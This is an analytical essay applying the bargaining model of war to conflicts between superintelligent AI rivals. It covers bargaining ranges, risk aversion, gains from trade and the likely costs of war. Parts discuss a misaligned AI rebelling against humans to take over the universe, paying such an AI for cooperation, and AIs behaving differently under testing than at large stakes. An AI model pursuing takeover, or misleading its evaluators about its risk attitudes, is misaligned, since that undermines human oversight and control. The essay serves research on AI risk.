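# The costs of war and the room for settlement between risk-neutral superintelligences

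## Why do the costs of war leave room for a settlement?

The bargaining model of war in political science treats war as a failed negotiation. Two rivals want the same territory, money or power. They can divide it by agreement or fight for it, and fighting uses up some of what they are fighting over. The standard version comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and a large formal literature builds on it.

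More recently, writers on AI safety have applied the model to conflicts in which at least one party is an AI system. In the most extreme case, both rivals are superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than humans at almost every task, including strategy and negotiation. Such rivals might waste very little by fighting, and they might value resources in a way that leaves them indifferent to risk. Both possibilities affect the model's main reason for expecting peace, which is that a settlement saves what war would waste.

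### Fearon's puzzle

Wars are costly, but people keep fighting them. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs, or they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Leaders may also fight even though they are rational and consider all the costs. Fearon's article is about this last case, although he thinks leaders who shift the costs onto others matter a great deal in practice.

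According to Fearon, many historians and political scientists saw nothing puzzling in such leaders going to war. In their view, each side expects to gain more than it will lose and no compromise would satisfy both, so they fight. Fearon's reply depends on when the gains and losses are counted.

If a war ends with one side holding 60 per cent of a disputed province, both sides would have done better to agree on that border before fighting, because they would have divided the province the same way without the deaths and destruction. Economists call an outcome inefficient when another feasible outcome would leave at least one side better off and neither worse off. By that standard, every war with any cost is inefficient *ex post* (judged after the fact).

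Before a war, or *ex ante*, the rivals don't know who would win, so they have to compare a settlement with a gamble. Fearon's central result is that, under fairly mild assumptions, the costs of war still guarantee a set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. This holds even if the costs are small, and even if each side expects war to bring it more than it costs.

A rival can prefer war to what it has now and still do better with a treaty. If it holds a tenth of the province and has an even chance of winning all of it, it may well expect to profit from war, even after the costs. But it would do better still with a treaty that gave it half the province, and its opponent, facing an even chance of losing everything, should be willing to sign. *Causes of War* (2024), a survey by Baliga and Sjöström, gives an example of such a bargain from 238 BC, when Carthage avoided a war with Rome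 by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

An explanation of war between rational rivals therefore has to show what keeps them from agreeing to the treaty. Many familiar explanations don't do this. Without a world government, for instance, nobody will stop a state from attacking, but that gives the state no reason to choose a costly attack over a deal that is worth more to it.

AI researchers have adopted the same standard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the parties' aims partly clash and partly overlap. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. War, legal disputes and the exhaustion of a shared fishery all lie off it.

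### What the model assumes

The rivals are A and B, and the stakes are everything they could divide between them, with a total size of 1. A settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. The result depends on a few assumptions, some of which fit superintelligences better than they fit states, and some perhaps worse.

One assumption is that each side is a unitary actor, meaning that it has one set of preferences and that whoever decides on war also bears the costs. States break this assumption whenever a ruling faction keeps the spoils and sends other people to die. A superintelligence might break it too, because it might consist of many copies or subsystems with somewhat different aims. If the part that chose war could capture the gains while another part absorbed the losses, war could benefit the part in charge even if it left the whole worse off.

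The stakes are perfectly divisible, so A's share can take any value from 0 to 1. Some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided this way. But Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often a real obstacle, because rivals can add money to the deal or link it to other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Computing hardware, energy and raw materials can be divided very finely, so dividing the stakes looks easy for AI rivals.

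In this model, war is a lottery. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes whatever is left of the stakes while the loser gets nothing. There are no draws, partial conquests or second wars. In the simplest version, both sides know p. Fearon's argument requires only that they know some true probability exists, because then they also know that a mutually acceptable deal exists, even if they disagree about where it lies.

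We assume that fighting destroys a share d > 0 of the stakes and that neither side likes fighting for its own sake. The second assumption may fail, because a highly intelligent rival could still enjoy war or value the other side's suffering, and might then count the fighting as a benefit.

Finally, both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-neutral side values a gamble over resources at its average payoff, so it values half the stakes for certain as much as an even chance of winning them all. A risk-averse side prefers the certain half, because each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Risk aversion therefore enlarges the room for a deal. If a side loved risk, there might be no room for one. Fearon compares a risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler and suspects that few leaders have been like that, with Hitler a possible exception.

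The basic model also leaves out the cost of staying armed in peacetime. Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this omission can matter, because a state may prefer war if deterring an attack forever costs more than fighting to remove the threat. Once the model includes the cost of deterrence, the costs of war alone are not enough to show that peace is better.

The case for treating two superintelligences as A and B draws on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, in which the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and humans. He considers whether the AI side would have goals that clash with the other party's, the ability to reason strategically, and enough power to be a threat. He expects AI systems to have goals because companies are trying to build systems that pursue them, and he expects clashes because more resources and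 more autonomy help with almost any goal. He holds that the structure of the game matters more than what the players are made of, so the analysis covers a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of lesser ones, or a government of AIs.

Goldstein excludes AI systems vastly stronger than humans from his argument. He reasons that the strategic model does not apply to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side's costs of conflict shrink away as the gap in power grows. This problem does not arise between two superintelligences of roughly similar strength, however far both exceed humans, but it would if one pulled far enough ahead of the other.

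Others have modelled AI rivals in much the same way. A draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, treats several advanced AIs as planning, power-seeking actors. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two agents bargain over a resource, with conflict as one option if talks fail. It assumes that neither has private information and that every commitment is credible, but it does not require the agents to maximise an expected payoff. These are modelling choices, and there is no superintelligence to test them against. They are a reasonable starting point because the bargaining model assumes something close to an agent that plans well, wants resources and can predict its rival, a description that states fit only loosely.

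### Deriving the range

Powell's notation, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize, makes the derivation short. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral.

If A fights, it wins with probability p and then holds 1 − d. Otherwise it holds nothing. Its average payoff from war is therefore p(1 − d), and a risk-neutral side values the war lottery at exactly that. The sure share that a side values the same as fighting is its certainty equivalent, and it is the least the side will accept. So A accepts any share x of at least

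p(1 − d).

B's average payoff from war is (1 − p)(1 − d) by the same reasoning. B accepts any settlement that leaves it at least this much, which means it will let A's share rise as far as

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) = p(1 − d) + d.

Any division from one of these limits to the other is at least as good as war for both sides, and any division strictly between them is better for both. These divisions form the bargaining range. Its width, the upper limit minus the lower one, is exactly d because p cancels out.

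The winner of a war receives 1 − d, so the two sides' expected payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − d. The odds of winning affect how this total is divided, but not its size. The payoffs from a settlement add up to 1, so the two sides together gain a surplus of d by settling.

Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the stakes, so that p = 0.6 and d = 0.1. War is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B. Both would therefore accept any settlement that gives A between 0.54 and 0.64, a range 0.10 wide. A would fight rather than accept 0.50, and B would fight rather than concede 0.70, because that would leave it with only 0.30.

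With the destroyed share held at 0.1, other odds give the following limits:

| A's chance of winning (p) | Least A will accept | Most B will concede to A | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.100 |
| 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.910 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.100 |

In the bottom row, B has almost no chance of winning and expects only 0.009 from a war, yet some of the settlements that A prefers to war would leave B with more than ten times as much. Even though A is almost certain to win, it has a reason to give up part of the prize to keep the rest undamaged.

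Giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning always produces a division inside the range. A then receives p instead of the p(1 − d) it would get from war, a gain of pd, and B gains (1 − p)d. In the example, a 60–40 split leaves A better off by 0.06 and B by 0.04. Baliga and Sjöström use this division to show that war is never the best available outcome for either side. Fearon's proof also starts from this division. He picks a margin smaller than either side's cost of war, and both sides then prefer any division that gives A a share within that margin of p to fighting.

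### Costs relative to the stakes

Fearon writes the range as p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B. This is the same as the range above if c<sub>A</sub> = pd and c<sub>B</sub> = (1 − p)d. With the numbers above, A's cost is 0.06 and B's is 0.04, so the range again runs from 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54 to 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64. A's cost is larger because damage to the prize affects only the winner, and A is more likely to win.

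In his own illustration, two people bargain over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30, and both can accept any split between $30 and $70. This range is $40 wide, the sum of both costs. In Powell's terms, d is 0.4 because the fight wastes $40 of the $100, and the lower limit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

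Fearon's version is more flexible. Its costs need not come out of the prize, so they can represent lost lives or spent weapons, and they can be far higher for one side than for the other. Powell's version represents all the waste with a single number, d, which is convenient for studying what happens as the waste gets small.

In either notation the costs are relative to the stakes. Fearon remarks that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in the model, even if neither expects much damage. Conversely, a very destructive war has low costs in the model if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a war destroys a billion dollars' worth of equipment. If the rivals are fighting over an oilfield worth two billion, d is 0.5. If they are fighting over assets worth a trillion, the same losses give a d of 0.001, and the bargaining range is 500 times narrower as a share of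 the stakes.

### Who takes the surplus

The width of the range shows that there are deals both rivals prefer to war, but it doesn't determine which one they strike. Within the range their interests are directly opposed, since every hundredth that A gains comes from B.

Suppose B can make a single final offer that A must take or leave. B offers 0.54, the least A will accept. A is then indifferent between the offer and war, and in equilibrium it accepts. B keeps 0.46, compared with the 0.36 it would expect from fighting, so it gets the whole surplus of 0.10. Powell gives this as a general result: when A is dissatisfied and B makes the offer, B's gain from settling equals what fighting would have destroyed. In Fearon's version, A gets the surplus instead, because it moves first and seizes as much as B will tolerate, which is 0.64 in the example. More even-handed bargaining would give A a share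 between 0.54 and 0.64, but the model does not determine the exact share.

The existing division of the stakes determines whether avoiding war requires a concession. If A already holds between 0.54 and 0.64, neither side gains by attacking, so the division can stay as it is. If A holds only 0.20, it is dissatisfied in Powell's sense, because it prefers war to the present arrangement. B should then hand over a further 0.34 of the stakes, because even that very large concession leaves B better off than war would. Powell finds this implication hard to reconcile with some history. He argues that Britain was less willing to grant what Hitler wanted in 1939 because it had become more certain of what that was. The simple model, which assumes a one-off bargain and full information, cannot explain such a war.

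Competing for the surplus can also cause a war that destroys it. Suppose each side tries to be the first to make a demand it cannot take back, and A commits to 0.64 at the same moment as B commits to 0.46. Each demand alone would have been just acceptable to the other side, but together they come to 1.10, which is more than there is to divide, so the two go to war. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which this happens even though neither side misjudges the other's strength. Each attempt to commit may fail, but both sides try when the cost of trying is small. If each attempt succeeds half the time, they go to war a quarter of the time. The rivals could avoid this by first agreeing not to make such attempts, but Baliga and Sjöström assume that no such agreement is possible, because trying to commit first is itself part of the bargaining. *A high-level model of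 AI bargaining* allows for the same failure between AI agents, with one locking in a demand for 50 per cent and the other for 70 per cent.

### Why bargaining can still fail

Fearon offers two main explanations for wars between rational rivals. The first is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or costs that the other doesn't. Each side can gain by exaggerating, so talking may not reveal where the range lies. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but one of them would later gain by breaking it.

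He adds a third possibility, which he finds less convincing, that the rivals cannot divide the prize. Powell treats this as a case of the commitment problem. The rivals could draw lots for the prize with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage, so the difficulty is whether the loser would honour the draw.

Greater intelligence does not obviously remove any of these obstacles. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining skill is distinct from general competence, citing humanity's record of wars. The comparison with humans has limits, since a superintelligence would presumably be good at bargaining too. But bargaining skill alone, even on both sides, does not reveal hidden facts or make it unprofitable to break a promise.

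The costs of war can leave room for a settlement even when the rivals bargain from chances of winning that add up to more than 1. The true chances, p and 1 − p, add up to 1, but there may be an excess, ε, in the chances they bargain from, because each is optimistic about its own strength or could improve its odds by striking first. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.5, so that ε is 0.1. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, A insists on at least 0.54 of them and B on at least 0.45. These demands add up to 0.99, so a deal is just possible.

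## Why do the costs stand alone when both sides are risk-neutral?

When two risk-neutral rivals with the same tastes settle, they gain only what fighting would have destroyed. For risk-averse rivals, a settlement also removes the chance of ending up with nothing, so they would have a reason to settle even if war destroyed nothing.

### Risk aversion creates its own bargaining range

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to every amount of resources. An agent prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. A risk-neutral agent's function is a straight line, such as u(x) = x, while a risk-averse agent's function flattens as resources grow, as u(x) = √x does. If x is the share of the stakes an agent holds, the square root function gives all of the stakes a value of 1 and a quarter of them a value of 0.5, so the first quarter is worth as much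 as the other three together.

Suppose both A and B have this square-root function, their chances of winning are equal, and war destroys nothing, so that p = 0.5 and d = 0. War gives A an equal chance of a value of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. A quarter of the stakes for certain is also worth 0.5, so A's certainty equivalent is 0.25. B will also accept a quarter, so A's share can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, a bargaining range that covers half the stakes.

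If both sides value resources linearly instead, war and a guaranteed half of the stakes are both worth 0.5 to each side. Each therefore insists on at least half, so the range of acceptable settlements shrinks to the single point 0.5, where both are indifferent between settling and fighting.

If even one side is risk-averse, there is again a range of deals that both would accept. If A is linear and B has the square-root function, A needs at least 0.5 of the stakes and B would settle for 0.25, so A's share can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares this kind of deal to insurance. The insurance company doesn't mind the risk of a loss that would ruin its customer, so both gain from the policy. B is like the customer, and in almost every deal it accepts less than half of the stakes in exchange for security.

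The table adds a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes, still at even odds. Each range gives the shares for A that both sides would accept.

| Who is risk-averse | Range, nothing destroyed | Width | Range, a tenth destroyed | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.225 to 0.775 | 0.55 |
| Only B | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.775 | 0.325 |
| Neither | 0.50 only | 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 |

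For two risk-averse rivals, the destruction widens an already large range by a tenth. For two risk-neutral rivals, it is the whole range.

With square-root utility on both sides, A's certainty equivalent is p²(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)²(1 − d). The width of the range is therefore

d + (1 − d) × 2p(1 − p).

The first term is the destroyed share, and the second is what the rivals gain by avoiding risk. The second term is largest when the odds are even, so risk aversion widens the room for settlement most between evenly matched rivals. If A has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war destroys nothing, the width is only about 0.02, because a war with a nearly certain outcome carries little risk.

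Some agents might even prefer risk. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a brain by the square of its size. To that agent, a 50% chance of getting all the matter in reach is worth twice as much as getting half of it for certain. Two such rivals still need not fight, because they could draw lots, as in Powell's argument, and get the same gamble without the destruction.

### Owning a share of the future in advance

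Tomasik puts the risk-neutral case in a different way. He imagines two factions racing to build the first AI that could control everything within reach. One faction wants to fill the future with flourishing minds, and the other wants to fill it with paperclips, a stock example of an arbitrary goal. The winner takes everything. If the first faction wins with probability p and values resources linearly, then

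p × u(everything) = u(p × everything).

A risk-neutral faction values a chance p of winning the whole future exactly as much as a guaranteed fraction p of it. We can therefore treat the two factions as if they already owned shares p and 1 − p of the future. A treaty that divides the future according to the odds gives each faction what it effectively had before. If the contest would destroy a share d of the future, neither faction gets that share unless they settle.

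In a footnote, Tomasik describes a case with no surplus. A paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, and both are risk-neutral. They are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third and a winner-takes-all contest at the same odds. He specifies that their goals are completely mutually exclusive. This condition matters because agents whose goals are partly compatible may still have something to trade.

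### Gains from wanting different things

Paperclip makers need planets rich in iron and carbon for steel, while the other faction needs stars to power its minds. Tomasik points out that both could gain by trading planets for stars, even if both are risk-neutral.

Suppose planets account for 0.8 of the value of the stakes to A and stars for the other 0.2, with the proportions reversed for B. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys nothing, war is worth 0.5 to each. But if A takes all the planets and B takes all the stars, each gets 0.8. Both gain 0.3 because each gets the things it values more, rather than a mixture of the two.

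The gain disappears if both sides value different resources in the same proportions. If planets are worth 0.8 to both, then B loses exactly as much value as A gains when A gets more planets, and the two sides' values for any settlement add up to 1. Superintelligences with very different goals could end up in this position. If both could turn matter into energy and back at the same rate, both would value planets relative to stars at that rate, whatever they meant to build.

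*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists more differences that could support trade in a technologically mature society. One side might value resources in our own solar system more than those in distant galaxies. One might want resources soon, while the other doesn't care when it gets them. The two sides might also differ in their attitudes to risks that no technology can remove, such as whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. According to the essay, trades that depend on differing predictions would probably be less common, because everyone would have access to superintelligent advice.

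Differences in patience work much like differences in taste. Suppose half the stakes become available now and half in the distant future. B values the two halves equally, but A puts 0.8 of the total value on the first half and 0.2 on the second. War at even odds is again worth 0.5 to each. If A takes four-fifths of the early half and B takes everything else, A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.6. They can't make this gain if they discount the future at the same rate, including zero. Forethought describes a process that could push rivals towards equal rates. Patient agents save and invest more, so over a long period they may come to control a growing share of resources.

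The rivals can also gain if the same resources can serve both their goals. Tomasik imagines a conflict between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50. A compromise might remove the animals that the preservationists care about least and keep the rest in forms that suffer less. Each side would then get 60 for certain. *Convergence and Compromise* calls such arrangements hybrid goods and gives the example of a society whose members are very happy and very wise.

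A shared goal doesn't always give rivals a reason to settle. If A and B both want to preserve the Earth and either would do so after winning, the Earth is safe whether or not they fight. They gain only if a settlement makes one side do something for the other that it wouldn't have done if it had won. Tomasik's staple maximiser, for instance, could use a design that holds paperclips inside its staples, but it wouldn't do so unless the paperclip maximiser gave it something in return.

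Some goals leave less surplus than the basic model predicts. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions positional goods, as when an owner of galaxies wants more giant works of art than its rival has. Suppose A and B each care only about the size of their lead over the other. Their leads always add up to zero, so neither can gain unless the other loses. Even a very destructive war then leaves no surplus for a settlement to divide, because equal losses don't change either side's lead.

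The costs of war therefore stand alone only under fairly strict conditions. Both rivals must value their own resources linearly. They must also place the same relative values on resources of different kinds, places and times, and be unable to use the same resources to serve both goals. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are especially unlikely when both views are linear and neither discounts the future, because the best use of resources on each view is likely to be so specific that no compromise could do much better than simply dividing the resources. This is a good reason to doubt that hybrid goods would be valuable, but it matters less for trades like planets for stars, where each side gets more of what it needs for its own project.

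According to the essay, similar goals can also leave less to trade than very different ones. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have little to offer each other, while either could make a good deal with an environmentalist. Two superintelligences with nearly the same design might likewise compete for exactly the same things.

Even small differences in what the two sides value could matter if war destroyed very little. Suppose A puts 0.51 of the value on planets and B puts 0.51 on stars. If A takes the planets and B takes the stars, they gain 0.01 each, or 0.02 together, which is 20 times the surplus from avoiding a war that would destroy a thousandth of the stakes.

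### Would superintelligences value resources linearly?

An AI's attitude to resources depends on what it wants them for. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) consider an AI that wants only paperclips and values twice as many exactly twice as much. If every extra unit of resources produces one more paperclip, and the AI knows this and acts on it, the AI must be risk-neutral in resources. The same goes for any other goal an AI could pursue indefinitely by making more copies of the same thing.

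The argument leaves open whether the AI would have that kind of goal. Tomasik suggests that many selfish agents would want one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten as backups, and would have little use for the rest of the universe. Such an agent would be extremely risk-averse in a contest for everything, because a tiny share would satisfy it. Intelligence alone doesn't seem to favour either kind of goal, since an agent can plan equally well for ten copies or for as many as possible.

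But an AI might have several goals, and Forethought argues that wealth changes which of them matter. People typically first satisfy the wants with the fastest-diminishing returns. As they grow richer, they spend each further unit on the want whose returns diminish most slowly, or may not diminish at all. The essay applies this to people who might be millions or billions of times richer after advanced AI, but the reasoning extends to an AI with mixed goals. The slow-diminishing want need not be noble, since someone might want to collect galaxies or have ever more shrines to themselves.

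For example, suppose the first unit of resources satisfies an AI's modest wants and is worth 1 point. Every unit, including the first, also adds 0.001 points towards a goal with no upper limit. Two such AIs would each have a 50% chance of winning a war over a prize, and the war would destroy nothing.

| Size of the prize | Least each AI will accept | Range for A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 5% | 5% to 95% |
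| 10,000 units | 45% | 45% to 55% |
| 1,000,000 units | 49.95% | 49.95% to 50.05% |

The AIs' goals stay the same, but they behave as if they were very risk-averse when the prize is small and nearly risk-neutral when it is large. In the larger contests, each would give up 500 units to be sure of meeting its modest wants. That amount stays fixed as the prize grows, so it becomes a negligible share of the prize.

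This argument works only if at least one of the AI's goals has no limit. If every goal has a ceiling, or if the value of each extra unit keeps falling, greater wealth never makes the AI value resources linearly. The argument shows that a small linear element in an AI's goals could make it nearly risk-neutral in a contest for the universe, but not how common such goals would be.

### Could developers make them risk-averse?

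Thornley and MacAskill propose that AI companies train AIs to be risk-averse in resources. They worry that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might rebel against humans. If such an AI values resources linearly and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

This is the certainty equivalent from the basic model, with p = 0.5 and d = 0. If the humans are risk-averse, both sides may still prefer some deal to conflict, as in the middle row of the first table, but any such deal would leave the AI with at least half. Thornley and MacAskill object that most of the universe would then go to paperclips, that an AI with so many resources might be able to seize the rest, and that the AI might not believe the offer.

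They recommend training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, in which the agent's willingness to gamble does not depend on how wealthy it already is. The utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>,

where w is wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of risk aversion. However large w becomes, the utility never reaches 1. With α = 0.01, even the universe is worth hardly more than a few thousand dollars, so an even chance of taking it over is worth about 0.5. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that such an AI would cooperate for a promised payment of about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay.

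By the same formula, an AI that was certain of being paid would accept about $70 instead of a 50% chance of everything. If two evenly matched superintelligences of this kind trusted each other to keep a deal, they would prefer almost any division of the universe to war, and the costs of fighting would hardly matter.

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a deal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to get paid than to win. If it is almost sure of winning, no payment will be enough. For a deal to work between two evenly matched rivals, each must think the other is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it.

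Risk aversion favours peace only if peace is the safer option. A settlement leaves a rival in existence, and a very cautious AI might want to remove any future threat. Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related worry that an AI might take over to make its long-run prospects less variable. They think this gives the AI only a very small reason to rebel, which slightly higher payments would outweigh. Their answer may not apply to two superintelligences, because the dangerous uncertainty would then come from the other party to the deal.

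A sophisticated AI might also reason its way out of risk aversion. Suppose that 100 copies of an AI each choose between 0.4 units for certain and an even chance of 1 unit, and that they care about the total. If they all gamble independently, they will get about 50 units in total, with little risk, instead of 40. Many risk-averse agents would therefore agree to gamble as a group. Thornley and MacAskill reply that CARA agents would not, since a CARA agent that rejects each gamble separately also rejects the whole set of independent gambles. In any case, a single war over everything is one gamble that all of an AI's copies win or lose together, so the argument for pooling would apply only if similar wars took place elsewhere and the AI cared about their combined outcome.

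Michael Dickens raised a more practical objection to Thornley and MacAskill's proposal. He argued that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence chosen preferences, and found it strange to expect that developers would fail to stop an AI from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, yet manage to make it cautious about doing so. He still thought the proposal was better than most. Thornley replied that he was unsure whether the training would work on a superintelligence, but that it had a better chance of working on less capable AIs, which could then help to align their successors.

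Another comment on the proposal argued for risk-seeking AIs, because an early takeover attempt that fails could warn people of the danger, while a cautious AI might wait until it was strong enough to succeed. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worried about losing such warnings. Thornley answered that humans could pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals, without risking a takeover.

The dispute about warnings concerns human safety and matters little to whether two superintelligences would settle, but Dickens's objection is directly relevant. If training fails to control what an AI wants, it may also fail to control how the AI values resources, and the AIs most likely to fight for the universe may be those whose training failed.

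### Risk attitudes in current models

Experiments with existing language models give some evidence on both questions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models play a hypothetical game in which they chose between an even chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a certain amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. They attribute newer models' greater consistency to a tendency to calculate the expected value and choose the larger number.

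Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models and varied more with the context. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more extreme and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that scaling does not inevitably produce risk neutrality. Training method may matter more than scale, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence models' attitudes to risk.

Deliberate training can change how a model answers. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically large ones. Training raised the rate at which it chose the cautious option from 2.45 per cent to between 46 and 67 per cent, depending on the method. The effect carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, but even with the most effective method the model still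 rejected the cautious option about a third of the time.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to build risk aversion into a model's character. They wrote first-person descriptions of a cautious agent and trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as though the description were always in front of them. The method worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on Alibaba's Qwen models. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

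None of these experiments offered a model a real chance to control anything of great value. A model may calculate an average, as in any word problem, and place no value on the tokens. Even if it did value them, its choices over small amounts might not show how it would choose over large ones. Thornley and MacAskill describe a CARA agent with α = 0.000001 that is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. It would look almost risk-neutral in an ordinary test, yet would give up an even chance of the universe for a 51 per cent chance of about $3.94 million. An AI with mixed goals could mislead testers in the other direction, by avoiding risks with small prizes and taking them with large ones.

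Even if most superintelligences were risk-averse, risk-neutral ones could make up a large part of those that came close to a war over everything. A rival that a small share would satisfy should settle early in most disputes, because the other side has to give up little. A risk-neutral rival demands a share nearly as large as its chance of winning.

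## How much would a war between superintelligences destroy?

Because the destroyed share, d, is measured against the stakes, its size depends on what the rivals want as well as on their weapons.

Fighting wrecks assets, it uses up resources such as energy and weapons, and it takes time during which neither side can put the stakes to use. Suppose a war wrecks a share w of the stakes, the two sides spend a share s of the remainder on fighting, and delay removes a share t of the value of the rest. The winner then receives

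1 − d = (1 − w)(1 − s)(1 − t).

If w is 0.2 and both s and t are 0.1, the winner receives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, so d is about 0.35. When all these losses are small, d is close to their sum, but one large loss is enough to make d large.

### What wars between states have cost

Wars between states give a rough baseline. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) follows 60 economies over 150 years. After a war of average intensity starts, output in the country where it is fought falls almost 10 per cent below its earlier trend, and the stock of buildings and machines shrinks sharply. It finds no fall in output in countries that fight only abroad. Their earlier working paper with the same title found a typical fall of 30 per cent in large wars between states.

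Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in a chapter for the International Monetary Fund, studied conflicts since the Second World War, most of them fairly small. They found a loss of about 7 per cent of output over five years, and the damage was still visible after ten. Output falls by about 3 per cent at the outset, which is less than half of the five-year loss, according to the IMF's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026).

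The value of d implied by a fall in yearly output depends on how long the fall lasts and on the discount rate. Suppose output stays 10 per cent below trend for ten years and then recovers completely. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the first ten years account for about 39 per cent of the present value of a steady, permanent income. Losing a tenth of the income in those years removes about 4 per cent of the total value, so d is about 0.04. If output never recovers, d is 0.10.

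Damage to capital can look much larger than lost output. The Kiel Institute's *Economic Fallout* estimated that by 2026 the Russian invasion would cost Ukraine about $120 billion in output and more than $950 billion in capital. Adding the two figures would count some losses twice, because a power station's value comes partly from the output it would have produced.

These figures leave out much of what the two sides spend on fighting, because national accounts count a new tank as output. Federle and colleagues point out that output can rise in wartime while people become worse off. They cite research that attributes American and British economic growth during both world wars to military spending. A country could spend a third of its output on a war and show no loss by this measure.

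The figures are also shares of a whole economy. If the rivals want only a border province or a few islands, the same war can cost more than the prize is worth. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina and the United Kingdom together sent several times as many troops as the islands had inhabitants. When a whole country is at stake, the evidence seems to support a d between a few per cent and a third, not counting the cost of the armies.

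### Rivals confined to Earth

Suppose A and B want the industry that already exists on Earth and expect to get most of their value from it within a few years. Chip plants, data centres and power stations are then a large part of what they are fighting over. These facilities are also the main targets, because a superintelligence runs in data centres, which need electricity, and it needs chip plants to replace the computers it loses.

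An army can be defeated in open country without damage to its side's factories, but to stop B from thinking, A has to damage B's computers, cut off their power or take control of them. If the computers and their power supply make up 80 per cent of the value of the stakes and the war destroys half of them, w is 0.4 even if nothing else is damaged. That would be a greater loss than in a typical large war between states.

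Taking control of the enemy's computers would do much less harm. If A broke into B's systems and locked B out, A would get the computers intact, and the war might be over within days. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that AI systems were improving quickly at cyberattacks, but success against human-built defences is weak evidence of how an attack on another superintelligence would go. B might wreck its own computers if it saw that it was losing them.

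Superintelligences' ability to copy themselves is another reason to expect a small d. Balima and colleagues list deaths, displacement and long-term harm to health and learning among the lasting damage that wars do to people. But a superintelligence could restore a lost copy of itself from a backup, with all its skills, as soon as it had a computer to run it on.

But copying replaces only labour, the part of an economy that already recovers fastest. According to Balima and colleagues, recovery after human wars comes mainly from labour, while capital and productivity lag behind. A superintelligence with a thousand backups and no working data centres would similarly have plenty of labour but no capital for it to use.

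They attribute the slow return of capital to lingering uncertainty, which discourages investment, and to a shortage of finance. This gives some reason for optimism, though, because a superintelligence that had won outright would have no rival left to fear, would not need to borrow, and could put everything it had into rebuilding.

The rivals might also limit the damage while they fought. Goldstein argues that limits on war depend on focal points, such as borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians, which are obvious enough that each side expects the other to respect them. He worries that humans and AIs would share too few of these. Two superintelligences would probably share more, since each would own data centres and want to capture the other's intact.

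A and B would find it harder than states do to limit a war's destruction by agreement. Two states can agree to spare each other's cities and still fight, because their armies are elsewhere. If A and B agreed to spare each other's data centres and power stations, they would have few ways left to defeat each other. They might agree to use only cyberattacks, but the side that was losing would then have a reason to start using bombs.

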